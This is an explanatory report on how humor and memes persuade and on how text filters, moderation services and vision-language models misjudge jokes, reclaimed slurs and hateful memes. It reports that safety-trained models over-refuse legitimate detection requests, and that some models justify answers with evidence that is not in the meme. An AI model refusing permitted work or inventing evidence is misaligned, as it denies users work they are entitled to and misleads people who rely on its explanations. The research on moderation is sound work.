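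By contrast, memes that criticized elites and sided with ordinary people gained credibility and engagement, even though participants saw them as biased. Hostility to elites was also one of the milder themes in the German far-right memes that Schmid, Schulze and Drexel studied on Telegram. Memes with this theme may help the Telegram channels more than openly extreme material does, although Yeon and colleagues did not study extremist memes.

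Discounting can also protect a meme from criticism. Lyons (2022), in *Insidiously Trivial*, showed 598 American adults a partisan claim about the closure of a biofuel operation in North Carolina. Some saw it as a meme and others as a news article on the Facebook page of Breitbart or the Huffington Post, with the same photograph in both. People expected the meme to have less influence than the article on themselves and others. They were also less likely to say they would post their disagreement with the meme, whether or not the claim favored their own party.

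The difference in willingness to disagree was small, and Lyons measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Participants also only guessed how much the meme would influence them. The finding is still a concern for counter-speech, because a false claim that looks too trivial to answer may go uncorrected.

Memes could also influence people indirectly, by interesting them in political news. Chmel, Savin and Delli Carpini (2024), in *Making Politics Attractive*, gave 616 Russian university students six short news reports and let them read or skip each one. Some students saw political news with a satirical meme, some with an ordinary picture, and others with no picture. On average, students paid more attention to the news when it came with a satirical meme. The effect was larger for students already interested in politics, perhaps because they were more likely to understand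 the joke. Memes might therefore widen the gap between people who follow politics and people who don't.

Zerback, Johann and Haas (2026), in *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults*, tested whether memes lead people to choose political information afterward. Before a national vote in Switzerland, they showed 584 adolescents political memes, non-political memes or no memes. The political memes, which were about a proposed ban on tobacco advertising or a vote on stamp duties, made participants more interested in the issues and made the issues seem more important, but did not affect which information participants selected.

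These results are compatible. In the Russian experiment, the meme was attached to the article, so students had both on the same screen, while the Swiss participants had to make a separate choice. A funny image may hold someone's attention on a text without giving them enough reason to look for another one. In the Swiss study, non-political memes also raised interest, though less, so the political content can't explain the whole effect.

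### Jokes that disparage a group

A joke about a minority might leave everyone's opinion of that minority unchanged and still affect how people treat its members. In 2004, the social psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson proposed an explanation called prejudiced norm theory. In their account, someone who jokes about a subject signals that the audience doesn't need to take it seriously. If people go along with the joke, the group is temporarily casual about prejudice. Prejudiced people who normally hold back for fear of disapproval may then feel free to act on views they already had. Miczo and Zhao describe this casual attitude as a norm of levity that justifies later prejudiced behavior.

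Ford and three colleagues tested the theory in two experiments published in 2008. In the first, men read sexist jokes, sexist statements that weren't jokes, or neutral jokes, and then said how much they would donate to a women's organization. Among the men who read the sexist jokes, those with more hostile attitudes toward women offered less. Attitudes did not predict the amount in the other two groups.

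In the second experiment, men watched comedy sketches and then divided budget cuts among several student organizations. After sexist sketches, but not after neutral ones, the men with more hostile attitudes cut more from the women's organization. They also tended to think others would approve of the cuts. This supports the theory's claim that jokes change what prejudiced people believe they can get away with.

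The comparison with serious sexist statements is the most important part of this evidence because it suggests that exposure to sexist content wasn't enough without the humor. The effect was limited to men who were already hostile, so the experiments don't show that sexist jokes make other men sexist. They also measured small decisions soon after the jokes, which leaves open how long the effect lasts and whether it extends to more serious behavior.

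Other people's reactions seem to affect how an audience interprets such material. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on an experiment in which people saw the same meme with different numbers of likes. Participants saw the meme as truth when it had more than 18,000 likes, but as prejudiced when it had only 12. They were also more likely to see it as true when the likes came from members of their own party. This is consistent with prejudiced norm theory, since a large number of likes suggests that nobody will object. Testing a meme without its likes and comments may therefore miss part of its effect.

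Ridicule can also harm the person it targets. *The surprising power of satire*, an article about research on the effects of satirical criticism, describes how satire can dehumanize people by making them seem to lack intelligence, emotional complexity or social refinement. The Daily Stormer told its writers in its style guide to use jokes to dehumanize the site's targets, so this research gives some support to Anglin's expectations. But mainstream satire could dehumanize an unpopular politician in the same way.

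Persuasion experiments can miss all of these effects if they only measure whether people agree with a message more than before. A prejudiced reader may already be at the extreme of an attitude scale, but a racist joke could still make that reader more willing to discriminate or less worried about what others would think.

### Applying the evidence to extremist and AI-made humor

Miczo and Zhao reviewed the design of 34 experiments on humor in the media, excluding advertising. Fifteen took their material from traditional media, such as television programs, while only four used posts by ordinary social media users. Seven studied satire and seven studied disparaging humor. The political comedy usually came from liberal hosts, whereas researchers often linked the disparaging humor to conservative ideologies. Comparing the two groups of studies therefore can't show whether a difference comes from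 the kind of joke or from its politics.

A more basic problem is that many experiments don't isolate humor. Researchers typically compare something funny with something that isn't, but a comedy clip and a news clip also differ in their presenters, pace and wording. In 23 of the 34 experiments, researchers asked participants how funny they found the material. Miczo and Zhao object that researchers often use such ratings only to confirm that one group saw funnier material. Only five experiments measured positive emotions after the joke, and ten measured neither emotion nor funniness. If half the participants laughed and half were offended, the average might not show it.

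This is especially likely with extremist jokes. According to a theory that several of the experiments used, people enjoy a joke more when they like the person telling it and dislike its target. An experiment that shows a racist meme to randomly chosen people will include many who would never visit the channel where it appeared. Their disgust could make the meme look harmless or even counterproductive. On the channel, most viewers may already agree with the message, so there are fewer people to persuade, but more of them might take the joke as permission.

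Regular readers of the Daily Stormer also saw the same few claims many times, while a participant in an experiment may see a message only once. Kumkale and Albarracín found that when the reason to discount a message came last, agreement rose by 0.24 standard deviations if people had seen the message repeatedly and by 0.11 if they had seen it once. Those experiments repeated messages at most five times and didn't use racist jokes, so they can't show what months of exposure would do, but they give reason to think that studies that show a message once could underestimate its effect.

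Whether a person or an AI model wrote the joke may matter less. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found that the earliest studies tended to show AI models as somewhat less persuasive than people, but by 2025 the pooled difference was close to zero. The researchers caution that newer studies also used conversation and personalization more, so the trend may not be due to better models. A meme can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can, so results from conversations may overstate what an AI-made meme would achieve.

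People may discount a message because AI made it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found in experiments that briefly warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the model noticeably less persuasive but did not remove its influence. Labeling a meme as AI-made might have a similar effect, though the label would not show which party the meme favored. People could also forget the label, as they can forget other reasons for discounting a message.

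AI-made memes can attract attention even if they don't change minds. An analysis of 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US presidential election found that the meme format was associated with more engagement, while AI-generated content was associated with more engagement only when combined with memes. Like the view counts on Telegram, engagement is weak evidence of persuasion. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) classed 71 of 112 recorded cases as broadly political, but calls the effect of misinformation on political attitudes the most fiercely argued question in the field. People can accept a new fact fairly readily and still keep their opinions, and research on humor shows the same pattern.

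## Why do automated text filters misjudge jokes?

Automated text filters misjudge jokes mainly because they score a post's wording rather than its point. A slur tends to raise the score whether the author means it, quotes it or is mocking the people who use it, while a joke that demeans a group in polite language may barely raise it. Filters built on large language models do better but still tend to miss implied hate more often than open hate.

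### How a filter turns a post into a decision

Most text filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. A classifier splits a post into words or parts of words, converts them to numbers, and combines these into a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a category such as hate speech. Simple classifiers add up a weight for each word. More recent ones also use the surrounding words, so "I hate Mondays" can score lower than "I hate" followed by the name of an ethnic group.

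*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how a website decides what to do with the score by choosing a threshold, such as 0.7, and a response to posts that exceed it. The site might delete them, hold them for a human reviewer or stop recommending them. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used classifier Perspective API, discourages sites from leaving the decision entirely to the software.

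To train a classifier, people label thousands of posts as hateful or harmless, and a program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels. Suppose that 95 of every 100 training posts containing a certain slur are hateful. A classifier that treats the slur as proof of hate gets those 95 right, so training has little left to correct. The other five may be jokes, quotations or complaints about the slur. To get them right, the classifier would have to learn a much subtler pattern from few examples.

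Neutral words can also mislead a classifier. In HateXplain, a research collection of labeled posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences containing ordinary names for marginalized groups were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of hate. Irony is harder to learn from labels because people often disagree about where it occurs, as annotators did in De Grazia and colleagues' study of sexist videos.

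Filters for false news have a similar problem with satire. *FakeSpotter* (2026) presents a tool for detecting viral misinformation and notes that satire and parody share many features with misinformation, including strong emotion, villains and claims that nobody could disprove. The tool can mark an ironic text as uncertain, but it can't tell whether the text is a joke or a sincere falsehood. According to the paper, any classifier that works from wording without information about the author's intent has this limit.

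### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live video site where viewers comment in a chat beside the stream. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages, and streamers can choose how strict it is. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested how well AutoMod detects hate speech. They used an automated account to post messages on their own streams, which only the research team could see. A second account recorded the messages that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded the ones AutoMod blocked and why.

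For the main test, the researchers ran more than 107,000 comments from four research collections through all the filters for discrimination and slurs, set to the strictest level.

| Collection | What it contains | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 19% | 91% |
| DynaHate | Text designed to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 59% |
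| ToxiGen | Machine-generated text, mostly implicit hate | 7% | 98% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts with implicit hate | 6% | 97% |
| All four | | 22% | 84% |

AutoMod let through 94% of the hateful messages in the Implicit Hate Corpus. It also did badly on SBIC, where a comment counted as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness rating. About 90% of all the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. In DynaHate, the collection with the most false positives, nearly 73% of the wrongly blocked messages contained profanity.

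To test the role of slurs directly, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC comments that AutoMod had passed and checked that none contained a slur. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups, AutoMod blocked all 110. Blocking them was correct, but the comments were already offensive without the slurs, as a hateful joke can be.

AutoMod also made the opposite mistake, blocking harmless messages that contained sensitive words. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write sentences that used them in educational or empowering ways, which Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. Because the researchers picked phrases likely to cause trouble, these rates don't show how often AutoMod blocks ordinary users. They do suggest that a comedian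 who repeats a bigot's words to ridicule them would have little chance of getting past the filter.

Irony can also depend on what someone else has just said, and AutoMod seems to ignore earlier messages. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments when they were sent alone, and the same 35 when they were mixed with 100 harmless ones. A reply such as "What a charming man" could be sincere or sarcastic depending on the previous message, but AutoMod would presumably treat both the same.

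The audit covered implicit hate in general, so it has no separate error rate for jokes. It also tested only one platform, in English, in December 2024 and January 2025.

### Commercial moderation services

Many websites rent a filter instead of building one. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five such services: Perspective API and products from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All five had trouble detecting implicit hate. Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful posts in a collection of long and mostly explicit comments, but 52% of those in ToxiGen, where most of the hate is implicit. Perspective API missed 21% and 75%, respectively.

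Google's service had a lower miss rate on ToxiGen, at 36%, but it wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless statements. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, though 200 of the 400 were harmless. A filter that flags nearly everything about a group will catch hateful jokes about it but also block the group's jokes about itself.

The researchers next compared sentences that differed only in the name of a group. Most names for marginalized groups produced higher hate scores than names for the corresponding majority, and the difference was largest for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. They also estimated how much each word contributed to the mistaken scores. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" pushed harmless statements toward a hate label, while words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" pushed hateful statements away from one. The second error is a particular problem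 for sarcasm, which often expresses contempt through words of praise.

Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the errors by hand. Depending on the service, implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, and posts arguing against hate made up 6% to 9% of the wrong flags. They also judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful, contrary to the original labels, so the raw scores somewhat understate the services' performance.

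A badly chosen threshold can also make a classifier look worse. Perspective API scored a random hateful ToxiGen statement higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. But it missed 75% of the hateful statements because they scored below the threshold, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

Classifiers can also fail to match a platform's written rules. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four classifiers on examples for Facebook's 41 hate speech rules, including harmless ones that closely resembled hateful ones. All four did better on severe violations, such as calls for violence, than on milder ones such as stereotyping, which is common in jokes. All except OpenAI's generally had high failure rates on the harmless examples.

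### Reclaimed slurs and jokes about oneself

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves as a sign of friendship, pride or self-mockery, known as reclaiming it. The same words from an outsider could be an attack. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied 300 online posts containing one of three slurs against Black people, gay people or women. They asked 21 members of the affected communities whether a filter should report each post, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then that its author did not.

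In one study, researchers compared Perspective API's score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For posts containing the n-word, the two differed by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective API had no information about who wrote the posts, and it never scored one containing the n-word below 0.40. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is also a slur for gay men.

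Annotators' decisions also depended on whom the slur was aimed at, including whether writers aimed it at themselves. A filter could therefore judge self-deprecating jokes better with information about the writer. But Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess people's identities for this purpose, because it would support surveillance.

Knowing the author's identity would not settle every case, because annotators who shared an identity still disagreed. Their overall agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers recruited them through groups for people in AI, so other members of these communities might answer differently. But if people who share an identity disagree this much, a filter can't match all of their judgments, and giving each post a single "correct" label hides the disagreement.

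Perspective API is being retired, and many platforms are turning to large language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems, four general-purpose and four designed for moderation, on the same 300 posts. None reliably matched the community annotators' judgments, and all eight did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

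A small postgraduate project, *Qualitative analysis*, found similar errors in Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. In one post, a woman taking out her braids made fun of how she was doing it. The students read this as a joke at her own expense, but the models called it offensive. The students chose the posts that caused the most disagreement, so the project doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

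### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a filter with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because hateful posts are rare. Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts are hateful, and a filter catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 4,000 hateful posts and 19,900 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its flags are correct.

The same filter would look far better in a typical research test, where half the posts are hateful. Given 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless posts, it would flag 4,000 hateful posts and 100 harmless ones, so almost 98% of its flags would be correct. Hartmann and colleagues used balanced collections like this. Such collections make it easier to compare services, but they don't show what share of flags would be correct on a real website.

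A filter's average catch rate can also hide a weakness on jokes. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 hateful posts in the illustration are jokes, and that the filter catches 40% of the jokes and 90% of the other hateful posts. It still catches 80% overall (400 jokes and 3,600 other posts). But 600 of the 1,000 posts it misses are jokes, so jokes make up a fifth of the hateful posts and three-fifths of the misses.

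### Ranking posts for human review

Hateful posts were even rarer on Twitter than in this illustration. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. If the illustrative filter had the same error rates on posts like these, only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

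The researchers checked the tweets again five months later and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets, although it was much more likely to remove scams and adult content. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate.

A test of several classifiers, including Perspective API and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, found that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless speech or leave up a substantial share of the hate in every language. Lowering a classifier's threshold to catch more hate sharply reduced precision, and raising it meant missing more hate. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision.

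Many of the classifiers' false positives were rude or profane tweets that did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of those with the highest 0.5% of hate scores. The classifiers also wrongly flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech. Comedians use profanity and quote hate speech too, so fully automated moderation would be especially likely to flag comedy by mistake. Tonneau and colleagues expect better models to reduce these errors only partly, because people agree only moderately on when offensive speech becomes hateful.

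The classifiers were much more useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. About half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, reviewers who read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets would find about 1,450 of the hateful ones, compared with about 93 if they read 32,000 at random. Most of the tweets they read would still be harmless, but nobody would lose a post just because of its score.

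A simulation of this kind of review ranked tweets by both their hate score and the engagement they received in the first ten minutes. With the number of moderators the company had reported, reviewers would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets on average across six languages, though results varied widely by language. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the engagement with hate in German, but a similar result in Arabic would require at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% in English would cost around 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

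Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than technical limits. This conclusion is more convincing for open hate than for jokes. Half the hateful tweets fell outside the top 3.2% of the ranking, and jokes without slurs are probably overrepresented among them. Reviewers working down the list might never reach those jokes unless they attracted attention quickly. The ranking results cover hateful tweets as a whole, so they can't confirm this.

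### How much large language models help

Large language models learn from far more text than the labeled posts used to train an ordinary classifier, so they are more likely to recognize an allusion or a stereotype. A platform can also give them its rules in plain language. When Shukla and colleagues gave several models Twitch's guidelines, the models detected hate better than AutoMod did.

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on jokes. Seven annotators labeled 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic text jokes as harmless, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 87.9% of the implicitly harmful jokes, close to its 90.4% for explicitly harmful ones. In Arabic, it caught 71.9% of the implicitly harmful jokes and 85.6% of the explicitly harmful ones. The older GPT-4o caught 78.7% of the implicitly harmful jokes in English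 but only 47.1% in Arabic.

These are large improvements on AutoMod's 6% or 7% for implicit hate, although the collections were different. Judging by the overall scores, GPT-5.2 also flagged about 8% of the harmless English jokes and 12% of the harmless Arabic ones. Both rates are at least four times the false positive rate in the illustration above. One model built for Arabic caught 92% of the implicitly harmful Arabic jokes, but given its low overall score, it must also have flagged about three-quarters of the harmless ones.

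Newer models do not always do better on this test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 65.3% of the implicitly harmful English jokes, compared with 76.4% for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharshar and colleagues found that the newer model more often classified harmful jokes as innocent fun. The test's labels are also debatable, because its guidelines count a joke as harmless only if it has no sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes. One joke labeled harmful is a mild pun about Viagra. A model's apparent mistake on such a joke may reflect a more sensible definition of harm.

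Sarcasm remains difficult for automated systems to detect. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compared models' labels with human labels on a standard dataset. GPT-4o's recall, averaged across sarcastic and sincere passages, was about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that sarcasm detectors are less accurate on varieties of English from countries where it is mainly a second language than on varieties such as British English. The wording of the instructions can also affect performance, according to *RAM-SD* (2026).

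Tests on implicit hate show a similar gap. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), language models with ordinary prompts caught between 42% and 59% of hateful posts on average. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o frequently misread hate expressed through metaphor. These tests mostly used models well behind the best available in late 2026, which may do better.

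Safety training can make a model worse at detecting implied hate speech by causing over-refusal, where the model declines legitimate requests. Some detection methods depend on the model spelling out the hateful message that a post implies. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that models often refuse to write anything that resembles hate speech, which limits how well they can detect it.

Giving models more background seems to help. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) explores having a language model write background information about a post for a classifier. A community-driven system that combines several AI agents caught 75% of hateful posts, and its overall score implies that it correctly passed about 97% of harmless ones. Its errors included posts with stereotypes that only people with wider social and political knowledge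 would understand.

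## How well do AI models understand hateful memes?

AI models can now usually describe a meme's picture and read its caption, but are less reliable at working out what the two mean together. In one 2026 test, four leading general-purpose models misjudged about 20% to 40% of memes. Smaller detectors trained on one collection of memes can do better on that collection, but often fail on other memes.

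### How harmless parts make a hateful meme

Suppose a photograph shows seagulls tearing open a bag of chips on a beach, and the caption is "The visitors from Northtown have arrived." The photograph and the caption are each harmless alone, but together they compare the people of Northtown, an invented town, to greedy pests. If the caption named a real ethnic or religious group, many platforms would treat the comparison as hate speech.

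The insult depends on connecting the picture with the caption. A viewer has to recognize the gulls, know that gulls steal food, and understand that the caption refers to the birds. A program that scores the picture and the caption separately and then averages the scores may miss the insult, because each can look harmless on its own.

Changing either the photograph or the caption is enough to remove the insult. The same caption is a greeting when it appears with a photograph of a tour bus, and the same photograph becomes part of a remark about birds when the caption is "The gulls have found our lunch."

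### The Hateful Memes Challenge

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) at Facebook built a test around swaps like these. They used the term "benign confounders" for near-copies of a hateful meme in which a new picture or caption makes the meme no longer hateful. A model that reads only captions has to give the same answer to a hateful meme and to a copy with a new picture, so it must get one of them wrong. A model that looks only at pictures has the same problem when the caption changes.

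The researchers started with more than a million images from public American social media groups. They removed memes containing slurs, since a model could catch those from the text alone. Annotators rebuilt suitable memes with licensed stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and other annotators rated how hateful the new versions were. For each hateful one, annotators then looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make it harmless. The process took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme and produced 10,000 memes.

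Half the memes in the test set were hateful, and most of those were hateful only because of the combination of picture and caption. Another 40% were benign confounders, which are hateful memes made harmless by changing the picture in half the cases and the caption in the other half. Even a text-only model that flagged the caption of every hateful meme would wrongly flag the 20% of test memes that kept such a caption but changed the picture.

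Guessing would get 50% of the test right. A model given only the pictures got about 53%, and one given only the text got 63%. The best model that combined them reached 69.5%, while trained non-experts reached 84.7%. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) quotes an earlier figure of 64.7% for the best model. The paper describes an entry that came third among 3,173 participants in the public competition but was still noticeably less accurate than people.

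*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that annotators had turned most of the hateful memes into harmless confounders by writing a caption that just described the picture. A model could therefore learn that plain descriptions are safe, without understanding the original insult. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that, for the competition, the organizers added new confounders that one of the existing models had misclassified.

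### Results from 2026

Researchers now mostly test vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Many of them can classify a meme from written instructions, without training on labeled memes.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh et al., May 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six smaller open models on the Hateful Memes collection. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 out of 100 and the open models scored between 45.8 and 63.1, where chance is about 50. These are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall separately for harmful and harmless memes, then average the two results.

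GPT-5.5's score is close to the 69.5% accuracy of the best model in 2020, although the measures are not identical. The older model had trained on thousands of memes from the same collection, while GPT-5.5 had only instructions. Even so, six years of AI progress made surprisingly little difference on this test.

GPT-5.5 did better on MuPHI than on Hateful Memes. Saha and colleagues designed MuPHI, a set of 1,630 captioned images, to be understood without recognizing an old television show or an internet celebrity. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on it, compared with 67.3 for the best open model. MuPHI covers fraud, physical harm and sexual content as well as hate speech, and its pictures are AI-generated, so it is not a direct substitute for real memes. But the higher score suggests that cultural references and questionable labels account for some of the model's errors on Hateful Memes.

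In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (September 2026), Sharma and Patil reported on four leading models that had classified 354 COVID-19 memes from the HarMeme collection. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful meme as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Accuracy | Ranking score (guessing = 50%) |
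|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 58% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 52% |

Accuracy makes these models look better than they are because the test has more harmless memes than harmful ones. Kimi classified almost 62% of the memes correctly but was barely better than chance at telling harmful memes from harmless ones.

Sharma and Patil's own detector, MemePIVOT, reached 88.0% accuracy after training on other memes from HarMeme. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models, which had to answer with a single digit using a one-sentence definition that covered anything with "the potential to cause harm." MemePIVOT had thousands of examples of how the annotators applied that definition. It is also cheaper to run than Gemini, which processed an average of nearly 1,400 tokens (pieces of text and image) per meme.

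But training on one collection may not help with another. When Sharma and Patil trained MemePIVOT on memes about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, it got 76.9% of the test memes from that collection right but only 61.1% of those in Hateful Memes. Saha and colleagues tested ProCap, an older detector trained on COVID-19 memes. Its macro-F1 was 80.8 on those memes, 49.8 on memes about American politics and 47.3 on Hateful Memes.

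Memes in the same collection often share people, events and jokes. A detector may learn that a particular politician's face usually comes with a harmful label, which doesn't help when the memes are about someone else. A high score on memes from one source is therefore weak evidence that the detector would work on memes from next year or from another platform.

Models appear to understand memes better when tested with multiple-choice questions. *M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, March 2026) tested eight open models on 609 questions about 307 memes from the Hateful Memes collection. About half the questions asked whether a meme was toxic. The others covered things such as its scene, the emotion it expressed and the background knowledge it required. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 86.4% correctly, while the worst answered 13.2% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among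 four answers. The three best models got about 95% of the other questions right but only 80% to 87% of those about toxicity.

These scores probably overstate what the models could do without a list of answers to choose from. A related model, Qwen3-VL, also wrote the questions, and human reviewers approved the toxicity question and its answer for only 307 of the original 1,000 memes. The review presumably removed many questions about memes that Qwen3-VL had misunderstood, which would make the test easier for other Qwen models. The three best performers were all from the Qwen family.

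Stronger models have come out since these studies, so the scores may understate what the best models could do in late 2026.

### Why models misjudge memes

An accuracy score doesn't show why a model made a mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, August 2026) examined the explanations that four older models gave for their answers on 500 Hateful Memes items, half of them hateful. The models, LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, caught between 32% and 57% of the hateful memes, depending on the model and its instructions. These rates are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform, but some of the same kinds of error appear in tests of newer ones.

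AI models' main problem with hateful memes is no longer misreading the picture or caption. Saha and colleagues compared six open models' explanations of 96 MuPHI images with explanations that people had checked. Each model described the picture and text adequately in at least 87.5% of cases. Older models sometimes invent evidence. LLaVA, for example, correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but justified its answer with a phrase that wasn't in the meme, and an accuracy score would still count that answer as correct.

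Connecting the picture and the caption is harder. The same six open models adequately explained why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76% of cases. In one MuPHI image, hundred-dollar bills emerge from a small machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks." Together, the picture and caption hint at counterfeiting. A model identified the bills and the machine but called the image harmless because the phrase is a common compliment.

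Saha and colleagues also compared answers on pairs of memes, one harmful and one harmless, that differed only in the caption or the picture. No open model got both versions right more than 35% of the time on MuPHI, or more than 25% on Hateful Memes. Flipping a coin for each version would get both right 25% of the time. GPT-5.5's higher overall scores suggest that stronger models make this kind of mistake less often.

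Models can also draw connections between unrelated text and images. De Giorgis and colleagues describe a meme that put disturbing text on an unrelated picture of a small marsupial. Qwen models interpreted the text correctly when asked about it alone, but when asked whether the meme was toxic, they treated the animal's friendly appearance as meaningful and reached the wrong conclusion.

#### Missing cultural knowledge

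Some memes can't be understood without outside information. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meme that pairs Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that the far right adopted as a symbol, with a caption welcoming someone to the neighborhood. A model that detects only a friendly frog will miss the threat. But people also use Pepe in ordinary jokes, which a model will misclassify if it treats every picture of him as hateful.

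Larger and newer models should recognize more of these references, and several models in the M-QUEST study did very well on questions about background knowledge. Such models will still have trouble with a symbol that became popular after their training or that only a small community uses. Extremists can also give a new meaning to a picture that a model already recognizes.

#### Taking irony literally

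One meme in the Hateful Memes dataset paired a photograph of a distressed immigrant family and a border agent with a caption about a family trip in Mexico. Claude 3 Haiku interpreted the meme as a description of a vacation. Qwen2 detected possible irony in the caption but nothing offensive. Detecting irony was not enough for Qwen2 to identify that the joke mocked the family's distress.

Newer models may understand hateful memes better. De Giorgis and colleagues discuss a meme that presented separate camp areas for a group as a kindness. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 read it as an example of inclusion, while Qwen3 recognized that it was about exclusion. But this is only one meme, and Qwen3 did worse than Qwen2.5 overall on M-QUEST's toxicity questions.

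#### Not identifying who is mocked

A model may recognize that a meme is a joke but misidentify its target. All four models in Chowdhury and colleagues' study did not flag a joke about a child with cancer, and LLaVA identified the man in the picture as its target. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku also flagged a neutral meme containing the word "Jewish," much as a text filter might flag a group's name.

Questions about a meme's target were also a problem in building M-QUEST. Human reviewers approved only 40% of the machine-written questions about the target community, compared with about 75% of those about a meme's text, objects or scene. The target community category included both the people a meme attacks and its intended audience, which may have made good questions harder to write.

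Better models can reduce such errors when the meme itself shows who the target is. If the meme could be either spreading a stereotype or mocking it, whether it is hateful may depend on the accompanying post. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tests models on 2,455 memes with and without their accompanying posts.

The Hateful Memes Challenge gives little information about how models treat satire of bigotry. Its benign confounders are mostly ordinary statements, such as descriptions of the picture, rather than jokes that use a stereotype to criticize prejudice. A model could do well on the test and still remove a lot of harmless satire.

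#### Disagreement about the label

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as hateful. The annotators who took the Hateful Memes test disagreed with its official labels on about 15% of the memes. Agreement among the people who rated the collection was 0.68 after correcting for chance. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a reasonable judgment, as with the disputed labels on text jokes.

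Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement. Kiela and colleagues counted attacks based on disease as hate speech, so a joke about a child with cancer could qualify. Someone else might call the joke cruel but reserve "hateful" for attacks on ethnic or religious groups. Chowdhury and colleagues did not define the word in their instructions to the models. *Beyond Hate* (2026) proposes separating uncivil memes from intolerant ones, which would let a platform treat rudeness differently from attacks on a group.

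When harm is defined broadly, satire can be labeled harmful. Sharma and Patil built MemeCF, a collection of memes labeled by GPT-5.5 and then checked by other models and people. Its harmful examples include a joke about drinking "responsibly," with the word in quotation marks, and a political meme that gives Donald Trump blank white eyes. Satirists routinely distort politicians' faces, so a detector trained on labels like these could learn to flag ordinary caricature.

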